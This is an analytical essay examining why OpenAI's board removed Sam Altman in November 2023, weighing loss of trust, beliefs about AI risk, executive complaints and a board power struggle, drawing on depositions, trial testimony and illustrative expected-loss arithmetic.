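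Altman denied on the stand that he had created any such culture. But he too said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust," while insisting he was "not trying to deceive the board," as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He and the directors agree that they distrusted him, but disagree about whether he deserved it.

This evidence is weakest on what D'Angelo privately thought, for which the main source is Toner's statement that all four had come to the same conclusion. He did join in the board's statements, and Field reports that he and the other three signed the document terminating Altman's employment on November 16, the day before the announcement.

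### Why the distrust led to a firing in November

Distrust of Altman was not new. In September 2022, Murati had given him a written list of complaints about his management that described constant panic and shifting priorities. Sutskever had been considering his removal for at least a year. If the directors had doubted Altman for so long, their doubts alone cannot explain why they fired him when they did.

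Sutskever approached Toner, who testified that his concerns and Murati's had materially advanced the board's own. Field also quotes Toner's complaint that, after the firing, Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her talks with the directors had been "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam".

The independent directors did not work at OpenAI, so when something went wrong between them and Altman, they had only his explanation and their own suspicion to go on. Then two of his most senior colleagues, who saw him every day, told them that he misled people inside the company too. This made it much harder to believe that each earlier incident had been a misunderstanding.

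The directors also had a fresh incident of their own that fall. Toner had co-written a paper in October that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, and she says matters came to a head after that. People familiar with the events told the Wall Street Journal that some directors compared notes on their separate conversations with Altman. They concluded that he had given one of them the false impression that another wanted Toner off the board. If that is right, they were no longer relying only on other people's stories about him. (By then there was also a possible majority for removal, which Sutskever had been waiting for.)

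So "loss of trust" was the immediate cause if it means that the independent directors stopped giving Altman the benefit of the doubt in the fall of 2023, after Sutskever and Murati had confirmed their suspicions. A vague unease going back years would be a background condition.

A quarrel over safety seems unlikely to have been the trigger. One possible cause was OpenAI's launch earlier that November of custom chatbots, a first step toward AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Platformer wrote that the release had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. But Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the launch, and he put lying at the top of his memo. Murati, who supplied most of his material, testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". If safety had been their real concern, it would be strange for both of them to complain so consistently about other things, in private,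 to directors who would have been receptive to complaints about safety.

### What the denials deny

Shear, Toner and WilmerHale all denied that safety was the reason, but each denied something slightly different. Shear's denial is the narrowest. He denied that there was a specific disagreement on safety, such as a dispute over whether to release a particular model. By adding that the reasoning was "completely different", he probably meant to rule out any argument about safety that the directors had given him. But he had not been there and could only report what he had heard.

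According to Robison's account of the Journal interview, Toner said the firing wasn't about AI safety. This goes further than her own post, in which she denied only a wish to slow the company down. A director can believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous without wanting to slow OpenAI down, for example because she thinks a less careful company would take the lead.

The sentence in the WilmerHale summary is the broadest in one respect, because "arise out of" could cover background causes as well as reasons. But it applies to specific concerns about product safety, security and the pace of development, and a general belief that AI could do enormous harm is not a concern about the safety of a product. The summary also presents loss of trust as what happened "instead", so it treats safety and trust as competing reasons. A director asked to choose between them would truthfully say trust,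 even if her beliefs about AI were what made an untrustworthy chief executive intolerable to her. The board member in the hospital example who says "we dismissed her for lying, not over infections" is in the same position.

Together, the denials are strong evidence against the idea that the directors removed Altman because they objected to particular safety decisions or wanted OpenAI to go slower. The denials don't rule out beliefs about risk as a background cause, but they don't support that explanation either, and it would be a mistake to treat what a denial leaves out as an admission.

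To close the gap, a director would have to say that the board would have fired the head of any company for the same conduct. Toner came close when she called the situation unworkable for a board, as did Sutskever with his remark about *any* grand goal. But some evidence points the other way. McCauley connected her worries about oversight with rising stakes for AI safety. Field reports that Murati texted Altman during the talks that Sunday night, saying the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". By then Murati was trying to get the decision reversed and may have put it crudely, but she had just heard the directors give their reasons.

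### Secondhand evidence and a rushed process

OpenAI's lawyer spent part of Sutskever's deposition challenging the sourcing of his memo. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the startup investment firm Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had more or less fired Brockman, which he had also heard from Murati and never checked with Brockman.

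In the memo, he named other people who might know something and suggested that the directors talk to two of them, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. Asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He admitted that he had only thought he knew whether Altman had supported or opposed the safety review, the subject of the alleged lie. He told the lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he said he had learned no new facts that changed his view. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience.

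Even Murati, the source of much of the memo, testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Her testimony and WilmerHale's criticisms together make a serious case that the directors decided badly.

Evidence that the directors were wrong to distrust Altman does not show that they fired him for some other reason. Suppose that the nurse's records in the hospital example are wrong, and the wards really did have 11 infections, as the director reported. The board has wronged her and may owe her damages, but it still dismissed her because it believed she had lied. In the same way, if every story that Murati passed on was mistaken, the four directors' distrust was unjustified, but it could have moved their votes just as strongly as long as they believed the stories.

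People have often confused the two questions, partly because the trial encouraged it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert on nonprofits, told the jury that it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information. The Mendocino Voice explains that he based his opinion on the assumption that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. His opinion supports the directors only if they were right about Altman, and it has no bearing on their motives.

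Weak evidence can also bear on motives, because directors who accept a dossier without checking it may have already made up their minds and wanted an excuse. The request to Sutskever for screenshots could have been an attempt to find out what was true or to build a case.

There are reasons to doubt that the dossier was an excuse. Toner's distrust began with her own experiences, such as the ChatGPT launch, which would stand even if the memo contained errors. The directors also talked directly with Murati, who knew firsthand how Altman treated her. She testified at the trial that he had at times been deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times. Her conversations with the directors don't independently confirm the memo, since she was the main source for both. The lawyers who had read the documents and interviewed members of the old board thought that the announcement accurately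 described the board's reasons.

The board did not hear Altman's side before firing him. That looks like the worst feature of the process, but it is also what one would expect from people who distrusted him. Sutskever had deliberately kept the memo from him, and Toner thought he could explain anything away. To someone who believed that, asking for his side would seem risky and unlikely to reveal much. Haste and secrecy would fit equally well with a board hurrying to use its majority, so they are poor evidence either way.

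Still, the directors could have called McGrew and Ryder, or hired a law firm before the vote instead of leaving that to their successors. Sutskever said in his deposition that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", but in November 2023 he and the others treated it as enough to fire Altman.

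## How could beliefs about AI risk make candor matter more?

The hospital board member who called infections crucial meant that a lie about infections can get a director fired when a lie about parking income would not. People who think safety was behind Altman's firing can similarly claim that the directors fired him because they had stopped trusting him, and that distrust was enough reason to fire him because of what they believed AI might do. This claim is true only under certain conditions, which are easier to see with a little arithmetic.

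### When distrust is enough

Imagine a director who votes to remove the chief executive whenever

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the chief executive misleads the board about something that matters, L is the loss if he does, and C is the harm from removing him, such as departing staff and lost business. The director measures L and C in the same units, according to what she cares about. Two directors who agree about every event can therefore assign different values to L and C.

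The table below keeps C at 10. The numbers are illustrative, and there is no sign that any OpenAI director did such a calculation.

| Chance of being misled (p) | Loss if misled (L) | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Keep |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Remove |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Keep |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Remove |

L might be 20 for a director who sees OpenAI as a software company, where misleading the board could lead to a failed product or a lawsuit. It might be 100 for a director who thinks a bad decision about advanced AI could seriously harm the public.

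If both put p at 0.3, they distrust the chief executive equally, but only the worried director votes to remove him. She can truthfully say she did it because she didn't trust him. But she would have kept him if she had thought AI less dangerous, so her belief about AI is a background cause of her vote.

In this model, fear of AI alone doesn't lead a director to fire the chief executive, since even the worried director keeps him when p is 0.05. That fits the history. McCauley joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice, and Toner joined in 2021. Both served alongside Altman for years before they voted to fire him, and nobody suggests that their worries about AI began in 2023.

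If p is 0.6, however, both the director who sees OpenAI as an ordinary software company and her colleague who worries about AI risk would vote to remove Altman. The colleague's worry, even if sincere, would not change the result.

Dividing both sides of the rule by L shows that each director acts once distrust, p, exceeds C/L. That threshold is 0.1 for the worried director and 0.5 for the other, so risk beliefs decide the vote only if p lies between 0.1 and 0.5. This range widens as the two directors' views of the danger move apart.

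It is hard to say whether OpenAI's directors were in such a band. Toner's statement that all four "just couldn't believe" what Altman told them suggests a high p, perhaps high enough for any board to act. But they had doubted him for a long time without acting, so if they reasoned in anything like this way, p × L must have been below C for most of that time.

The multiplication also affects how much new evidence matters. If both directors read the same screenshots and draw the same conclusion about the chief executive's honesty, so that p rises from 0.05 to 0.3, the expected loss rises by 5 for the director with an L of 20 and by 25, five times as much, for the director with an L of 100.

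A real board can also do something milder, such as issuing a warning. Suppose a warning causes a loss of 1 and cuts p by a fifth, from 0.3 to 0.24. When L is 20, the total expected loss is 5.8 with a warning, 6 with no action and 10 with removal. When L is 100, it is 25 with a warning and still 10 with removal, so a warning is inadequate for the worried director because too much risk remains. A warning would also seem of little use to directors who thought, as Toner did, that Altman could always explain things away.

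The rule also simplifies by assuming that the next chief executive will be honest. Strictly, p should be the chance of being misled by the current chief executive minus the chance of being misled by the likely replacement. The directors chose Murati as interim chief executive after she helped supply the evidence against Altman, so they presumably trusted her more than him.

### Higher stakes

Safety could most obviously enter the calculation by raising L. McCauley's deposition is the best evidence that it did so for a director. She described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the company's for-profit arm at a time when, as The Mendocino Voice quotes her, "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher."

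The reporter added the words in brackets. Without them, "the stakes" could include money or the company's influence, so the quotation's meaning depends partly on how the reporter understood her answer. The natural reading is still that she meant safety. McCauley said she had joined a board that seemed "oriented around its mission" and built to withstand pressure from investors. That arrangement worked only if management kept the directors informed.

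She was also talking about the future, and did not say that any product OpenAI had released was dangerous. A director can think today's models are fairly harmless and still refuse to keep a chief executive she can't rely on, because replacing him may be harder later.

Rising stakes could then help explain the timing. If p stays at 0.3 and C at 10, the director changes her vote when L passes about 33, even though she has learned nothing new about the chief executive. But rising stakes better explain why the firing happened that year than why it happened in November. OpenAI's technology had been improving for years, whereas the confirmation from Sutskever and Murati came that fall. A sudden scientific breakthrough would better explain November, but Toner rejected speculation that one had frightened the board, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner,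 2024).

### A lower cost of removal

Concern about safety can also lower C, because a director who cares mainly about AI's effects may give less weight to the company's commercial losses. Toner's most notorious remark seems to show this.

After the firing, the executives met with the board and argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but at the time his own answer was "definitely 'No'".

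Toner was answering people who claimed that the directors' duty required them to take Altman back, though out of context her remark sounds like a wish to wreck the company. She was separating the mission from the company. Directors of an ordinary business can hardly do that, since its destruction is about the worst result they can imagine. For a director of this nonprofit, the company was supposed to serve the mission, and in principle it could become a bad means to that end.

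The remark is much weaker evidence about the vote itself. Toner made it after the firing, when the executives were already predicting collapse. The WilmerHale lawyers found that the directors had not expected to destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". He therefore expected the removal to do little harm because he had misjudged the staff, which had nothing to do with AI. Indifference to commercial loss may do more to explain why Toner held out over the following days than why she voted to fire Altman.

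Even someone devoted to the mission could have reason to worry about the company failing, because losing the investors would also damage the mission if it needs expensive computers. According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI played the jury parts of McCauley's and Murati's depositions to show that the company's leaders thought massive outside investment was necessary. Under cross-examination, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that commercial AI products required huge computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Someone who agrees with her can give commercial losses less weight.

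Murati's case shows how much the decision to remove a chief executive depends on C. She had firsthand reasons to distrust Altman and had given Sutskever most of his evidence. Yet Khaleej Times reports that she testified she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". In the table's terms, a director with p at 0.3 and L at 100 removes the chief executive when C is 10 and keeps him when C is 40, even if her trust in him and her fear of AI stay the same.

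### An untruth about safety

The alleged dishonesty can also be about safety, in which case safety affects p. Murati testified about one such incident, which involved a new model and the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release.

Mira Murati said Altman told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), she then checked with Jason Kwon, whom it identifies as the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing." *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

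The directors knew of this allegation when they voted, because Sutskever had put it in his memo. But he had never spoken to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him at his deposition whether the model, which she called GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board, he said he did not know. Murati is a much better witness to the incident because she had heard both accounts herself.

An example shows how such an incident might change a director's estimate. Say she starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the chief executive is willing to mislead people about safety checks. If he is, she expects to find a conflict like the one between Altman and Kwon 60 percent of the time. If he is not, she still expects to find one 10 percent of the time, because people misunderstand one another. Once she learns of the conflict, the chance that he is willing to mislead people becomes

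0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

If her p is 0.4, then p × L is 40 when L is 100, and she votes to remove him. When L is 20, it is only 8, and she votes to keep him. If we change the second assumption so that honest executives and their lawyers contradict each other 40 percent of the time, the conflict raises her estimate to only about 14 percent instead of 40.

Even a director who expects AI to be harmless would think less of a chief executive who gave a false account of a safety review, just as he would if the account concerned a tax audit. But his beliefs about AI risk may change whether he counts the review as "something that matters". A director who thinks the safety board is mostly paperwork may see the incident as one more quarrel between executives, while one who thinks the board is among the few protections against a dangerous release would consider its review close to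 the worst thing a chief executive could be dishonest about.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three GPT-4 enhancements. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Because Altman was speaking to the directors themselves, this incident is better evidence than Murati's story for judging whether they could rely on what he told them.

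The complaint in both incidents was that Altman gave a false account of a safety check. Neither incident shows that a director objected to releasing the model. Schizer, the nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid, made the same distinction at the trial. He said that a board could not accept it if a chief executive skipped a safety review and falsely told others that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. His point holds whether or not Musk's lawyers proved the facts he assumed, because a safety review protects the public only if the people relying on it know whether it took place.

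### A board with a mission to protect

Safety also affected the decision through the nonprofit's charter, long before anyone made any allegations. The mission influenced who joined the board and determined what they had to oversee.

Schizer told the jury that OpenAI had described safety as a key part of its mission and said it would put safety ahead of profit, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive was one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that directors could properly dismiss one who was not advancing the mission. On this view, the directors had to assign L a large value, whatever they privately thought. Similarly, a hospital board member who thinks the fear of infections is overblown still has to take infection figures seriously if the charter puts patients'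 safety first.

Duty to the mission and beliefs about AI risk are different motives, although they usually lead to the same decision. A director with no special fear of AI might vote to remove Altman because she had agreed to supervise a company that was supposed to be careful, and could not do that without reliable information. Safety would be a background cause of her vote, but through the duties of her job rather than her own fear.

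The choice of directors after the firing gives some idea of how much the old board's makeup mattered. Musk's lawyers contrasted the former directors' expertise in AI safety and governance with the candidates suggested by Microsoft's Nadella. Nadella agreed that he had suggested "mostly general business leaders", and said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety", according to California Insider. He thought the challenge was finding people mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Nadella's description supports the point that he was looking for different qualities in a director, which is narrower than the decline Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to see.

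This is the best documented of the ways safety could have mattered, but it explains the least about why the board fired Altman in November, because OpenAI had the same mission during all the years the board kept him. The charter can explain why the directors needed to be able to trust Altman, but not how much distrust it took before they fired him.

### How Toner and McCauley made the connection

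Two of the four directors, Toner and McCauley, made this connection in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that they decided to remove Altman and "salvage" the company's regulatory structure after long-standing patterns in his behavior had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols."

In that sentence, they objected to Altman's behavior and said it harmed the board's oversight, which was supposed to cover internal safety protocols, among other things. They did not say that the protocols were bad or that OpenAI had released something it should have held back.

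This is close to p × L. Their doubts about Altman correspond to p. Their reference to safety protocols partly explains why L would be large, although "key decisions" covers much more than safety, and they did not say how much each counted. Neither claimed in that sentence that she would have kept a chief executive who behaved the same way at a less dangerous company.

The article's main argument was about regulation. Toner and McCauley thought that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. But their experience convinced them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner).

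Candor might also matter more at an AI company than elsewhere if the company has few outside checks. In many dangerous industries, a regulator inspects the product without having to take the chief executive's word for anything. If OpenAI's board was the main outside check on the company and learned most of what it knew from Altman, a misleading answer from him could disable that check. A director who doubted that anyone else would catch a mistake would have reason to set L even higher.

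Toner and McCauley wrote this six months after the firing, in an article meant to persuade governments to act, so they had a reason to emphasize the connection with safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control extremely capable AI, had also resigned that month and complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". His resignation and complaint could have changed how the two former directors described their decision.

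In her podcast interview the same week, Toner instead emphasized what Altman had withheld or misrepresented, and his alleged attempt to get her off the board. By the time of that attempt, she said, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. The two accounts are compatible, since the interview is mostly about why p was high and the other account also gives a reason for thinking L was large. But incidents unrelated to any safety procedure could raise p too.

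### Could anything count against this explanation?

A fair objection is that people can claim a background cause for almost any decision. Some of OpenAI's directors were worried about AI, so someone who wants safety to be the cause can always say that this worry influenced their decision. If a director denies it, he can reply that she didn't notice the influence, so no testimony could prove him wrong.

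That would be a good objection to a claim that risk beliefs must have mattered somehow. It is weaker against the claim that the directors would have kept Altman if L had been smaller, because several possible findings would count against that claim.

The most useful would be a director with weak risk beliefs who had the same evidence as the others and voted the same way. Such a vote would suggest that p was high enough to remove Altman without any special worry about AI. (It would not be decisive, because the director might have put an unusually low value on C, or have had another reason of his own.)

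Soon after the firing, IMD, a business school, noted that the three directors who had lost their seats, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner, were all known for their concern about AI's possible harms. D'Angelo had kept his seat, so his absence from that list is not evidence of what he believed. How his vote compares with the others needs separate treatment.

Notes or messages from before the vote could also count against the explanation. If the directors had written that no board anywhere could work with Altman, that would put p above the range where beliefs about risk make a difference. The closest available evidence is Toner's later remark that the situation was unworkable for a board, but directors who think little can go wrong might tolerate an unworkable board.

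If the directors were just as disturbed by a misleading story about office politics as by one about a safety check, that would suggest the subject of the dishonesty mattered little to them. Sutskever's memo is weak evidence for this, since most of it is about management. Its readers may have weighed its contents differently, but they have not said publicly which parts influenced them most.

On the other side, McCauley's testimony about the stakes, the Economist article, and Murati's text that the directors did not want Altman's "hand on agi" are what we would expect if L mattered. All three come from after the vote. Together they make it likely that beliefs about AI made the directors' distrust matter more in their decision. They don't establish that distrust alone would have been insufficient for the directors to fire Altman.

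### When worry about AI favors keeping the chief executive

Campbell's testimony shows that being more worried about AI risk does not always make someone more willing to remove the chief executive, although it has in every case so far. She worked on safety at OpenAI and cared enough about it to leave when the company dissolved her team in 2024, but in November 2023 she signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return.

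She told the jury she had signed because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less committed to safety. At the time, she thought Altman's return was the best way to keep the company from falling apart.

Campbell had little reason to invent a flattering explanation for supporting Altman. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and she was one of 12 former employees, most of whom had worked in safety or policy, who took part in a 2025 court filing in his case (Fortune, 2025). However, she was recalling her motives more than two years later, and we can't infer from one signature why hundreds of other people signed. Her account does show that a person can want Altman back *because* she is worried about AI.

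The rule can accommodate her if it includes the danger created by removal. Let q be the chance that removing the chief executive sends the staff to a less careful company, and M the harm if that happens. The worried director should then remove him only if

p × L > C + q × M

With her earlier values, p is 0.3, L is 100 and C is 10, so the left side is still 30. If q is 0.5 and M is 80, the right side is 50 and she keeps him. If she thinks nobody will leave, q is zero and she removes him, as before.

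Assuming AI is more dangerous no longer settles whether to fire the chief executive, because it increases M as well as L. Doubling both gives 60 on the left and 90 on the right, so the board keeps the chief executive. As the assumed danger grows, the commercial cost matters less, and the decision depends increasingly on whether an untrustworthy chief executive at OpenAI is more dangerous than OpenAI's researchers working elsewhere, which people who are equally frightened of AI can disagree about.

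They can also disagree because they decided at different times. When the directors voted, they did not expect the staff to revolt, so q would have seemed small. By the time Campbell signed, Microsoft had publicly offered everyone a job. She could have shared all of the directors' beliefs about AI and all of their distrust of Altman, and still thought he should come back.

Toner faced the same threat of collapse in her meeting with the executives but, according to Sutskever, was not persuaded that the mission required Altman's return. She and Campbell both worried about AI but disagreed about whether saving OpenAI was the safer choice.

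## Do the rival explanations fit the record better?

Distrust of Altman fits the record well, but another explanation might fit it as well or better. The main alternatives are a dispute over safety policy, complaints from executives, a struggle for power, and the directors' outside ties. Political scientists often compare explanations of a single event by process tracing: they work out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then look for it.

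### Two kinds of test

If an explanation is true, certain evidence has to exist. If the hospital board dismissed its director over the false infection figures, its members must have known about the nurse's records before they voted. If the envelope arrived the day after the vote, the explanation is wrong. If it arrived three days before, the explanation survives but gains little support, since the members could have read the records and still dismissed her over something else. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this a hoop test, because an explanation has to pass through the hoop to remain possible.

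A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be surprising unless the explanation were true, such as a text message, sent the night before the vote, in which one member tells another that she can't work with someone who hid 20 infections. Finding that message would nearly settle the matter, but not finding it would mean little, because people seldom write down their reasons so explicitly.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a dispute over a product launch triggered Altman's firing. Then minutes turn up in which the directors tell him to delay a launch, a week before the vote, and he refuses. Say the chance of such minutes turning up is 30 percent if a launch dispute was the trigger and 1 percent if it was not. The likelihood ratio is

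0.30 / 0.01 = 30

The discovery multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 30, which makes them 30 to 4, or a probability of about 88 percent. If no minutes turn up, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71, and the probability falls only from 20 percent to 15.

If two explanations make a piece of evidence equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence can't help us choose between them, however dramatic it is. Sutskever's disappearing email is an example, since a frightened subordinate and a plotter would both have used one. A factor that didn't trigger the firing may still have contributed to it in a smaller way.

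### A dispute over safety or speed

Many outsiders reached for this explanation in the first days. The technology journalists Kara Swisher and Alex Heath connected the firing with opposition to Altman's pursuit of profit, which they said came to a head at the developer conference where he launched the custom chatbots. Some employees had understood Sutskever's remarks to the staff similarly. Platformer pointed to a different conflict, between Altman's job running an organization that was supposed to promote caution and his effort to raise billions for a new AI chip company, which could speed up AI development considerably. News reports that week also described a letter in which researchers warned the board about Q*, an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning, but none of the four directors has publicly given it as a reason for the vote.

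Other evidence supports the safety explanation better. Sutskever had raised alarms about Altman's inattention to AI's risks, according to Fortune (2024). Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Robertson and colleagues take to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Someone concerned about safety could also fairly object to at least one release. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety committee it shared with OpenAI, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts this deployment among the red flags that led to the firing.

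If a policy dispute was the trigger, though, the directors must have wanted to change some decision and Altman must have resisted. It is hard to find such a case. They did not know that ChatGPT was about to launch, so they could not have opposed it. Altman told them that the safety committee had approved the three GPT-4 enhancements. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he did not tell them about the India test. The argument about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review was between Altman and Murati. Nothing in the public record shows the directors voting on a contested launch, or asking Altman to delay one and being refused.

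Directors can't object to decisions that nobody tells them about, which is a good reason not to apply this hoop test to 2022. By the fall of 2023, however, they knew about several of these incidents and could have changed the policy itself, by requiring the safety board to clear every major release, or ordered a delay. Their authority went much further than that. Less than two months before the firing, Platformer's reporter had asked Toner on stage how she thought about her power to halt the company's work on AGI.

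The directors' actions after the vote also fit this explanation poorly. They announced no change to any product. They put Murati, who had been running OpenAI's product work, in charge, and then replaced her with Shear. Shear had said publicly that September that he favored slowing AI development, so his appointment is slight evidence for a dispute over speed. But in the post where he denied that there had been a specific disagreement on safety, he also wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. The directors may have been willing to agree to almost anything by that Sunday, but this would still be an odd thing to agree to if they had just fired someone for commercializing the models too fast.

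Some complaints against Altman were unrelated to safety. Robertson and colleagues, summarizing one day of Toner's testimony, wrote that the removal was *primarily* about Altman's lack of candor over his interest in the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. The directors had been surprised to learn that he personally owned the fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. "Primarily" may be the reporter's word, and it is hard to reconcile with Toner's statement that no one action led to the firing. Still, Toner probably would not have left that impression if she had been describing a dispute over safety policy.

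Toner's remarks about OpenAI's safety board also give little sign of an escalating dispute. She said its methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which is hardly praise but does describe improvement.

So the policy dispute is a poor explanation for what triggered the firing. The safety decisions still mattered because some of the incidents that made the directors lose trust arose from them. If Altman had told the board about the India test beforehand, the directors might have objected, which would have created a real policy dispute, but he did not tell them.

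### Complaints from executives

The order of events favors this explanation, since the process began when Sutskever approached Toner. He testified that he had not interacted with her or McCauley very often in 2023, so a complaint from the chief scientist about the chief executive would have been hard to dismiss as ordinary grumbling. According to Fortune, The New York Times reported that the board "in part seized upon" Murati's criticism. The directors heard from both executives before they voted, so the explanation passes its most important test.

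The launch of ChatGPT had given the directors a grievance of their own a year earlier, so the executives didn't necessarily create the distrust. Sutskever and Murati started the removal in the sense that talks about removing Altman grew out of what they said, but the directors were ready to listen.

Only some of their complaints differed from the board's complaint about candor. Murati's 2022 document, which Field quotes at length, was largely about ordinary management. She wrote that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything, and "do it fast", because of constant pressure to change priorities. She also wrote that Altman often told her the company or some person was not moving fast enough, while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong.

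In this complaint about speed, Murati was asking for a settled plan and a boss who used the proper channels, not warning that the technology was dangerous. Someone looking for a safety dispute could easily quote it as evidence of one.

Her complaint at the trial, as Khaleej Times reported it, is harder to classify. Telling different people opposite things is bad management, because they will work against each other. It is also a failure of candor, because at least one of them is misled about what Altman thinks. Much of Sutskever's memo described this kind of behavior, so it makes little sense to ask whether the directors reacted to the management problem or to the dishonesty.

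Indecision and shifting priorities are easier to separate from dishonesty, and there is some reason to think they would not have been enough to get Altman fired. Murati testified that after he returned, he still put off decisions, or avoided controversial ones altogether, and told people what they wanted to hear. The new board kept him anyway. This is only weak evidence of what the old board would have tolerated, because the new members had just seen what happened when a board removed him. But the old board's announcement did not mention management either, and if the directors had fired him for running the company chaotically, they could have said so with much less embarrassment than they caused by questioning his honesty.

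The complaints probably affected the vote more by confirming what the directors already suspected than by giving them a separate reason to fire Altman. The directors may also have felt sorry for the executives and wanted to help.

### A struggle for power

Altman's side was quick to describe the firing this way. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Hagey, the Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, gave a milder version. In an interview summarized in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, she described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board", though she also cited cases in which the directors felt misled.

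The struggle became open in a dispute over Toner's paper. Altman met her to discuss it, then complained in an email that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Al-Sibai recounts the email from a New York Times report in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later apologized to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it, according to The New Yorker.

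Sutskever also objected to Toner's paper. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he calls it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and he testified that "at least at one point" he expressed support for it. So Altman's wanting Toner gone does not by itself prove that he was trying to take control of the board. A chief executive could reasonably be annoyed when one of his directors praises a competitor in print.

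The more damaging allegation concerned how Altman tried to remove Toner. According to Robertson and colleagues, he told Sutskever that another director, McCauley, had suggested Toner resign, and McCauley said she had never suggested it. Someone familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. If McCauley is right, he was maneuvering for control of the board and telling a director something untrue. The incident supports the power explanation and the distrust explanation about equally.

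Sutskever had a grievance of his own. Bloomberg reported that Altman reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. The memo's section on Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher whose promotion had reportedly upset Sutskever, includes the charge of "undermining Ilya". This grievance very likely influenced him.

By November 2023, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. His reduced role and Toner's paper both date from that October, too late to have given him the idea, though they could have hardened his view or made him act sooner. An older rivalry between the two men might still be behind the firing, but we would need evidence of it.

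His support for removing Toner is also strange if he was carrying out a long-standing plan. Any vote against Altman needed four directors, and she was one of the only four he could hope for, so he would have wanted to keep her if he had such a plan. He might have agreed with Altman to avoid suspicion, or spoken before he had decided to act. He did not say when the conversation took place, so it is impossible to tell.

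Personal ambition does not fit the four directors' actions well. They gave the top job to Murati and then to an outsider instead of taking it themselves, and the independent directors had no equity.

Nadella's remark about jealousy is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he had not known about the firing beforehand and could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons. The American Bazaar gives his fuller wording as "there must have been some jealousies or communications or what have you", which sounds like a guess. The "communications" part is also close to the board's original explanation.

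A more plausible version of the power explanation is that the two sides were fighting over whether the board could control Altman. That fits nearly everything in the record, including the long deadlock over new directors. However, it does not really compete with the explanation that the board distrusted Altman, because directors who trust a chief executive have much less reason to fight him over board seats.

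A struggle over who runs OpenAI isn't cleanly separate from AI either, because for someone who thinks AGI is coming, it is partly a struggle over who will control AGI. Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer in a 2025 deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that deciding between such people will be like "choosing between different politicians". He may have been less resigned about this in 2023.

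### Effective altruism and Anthropic

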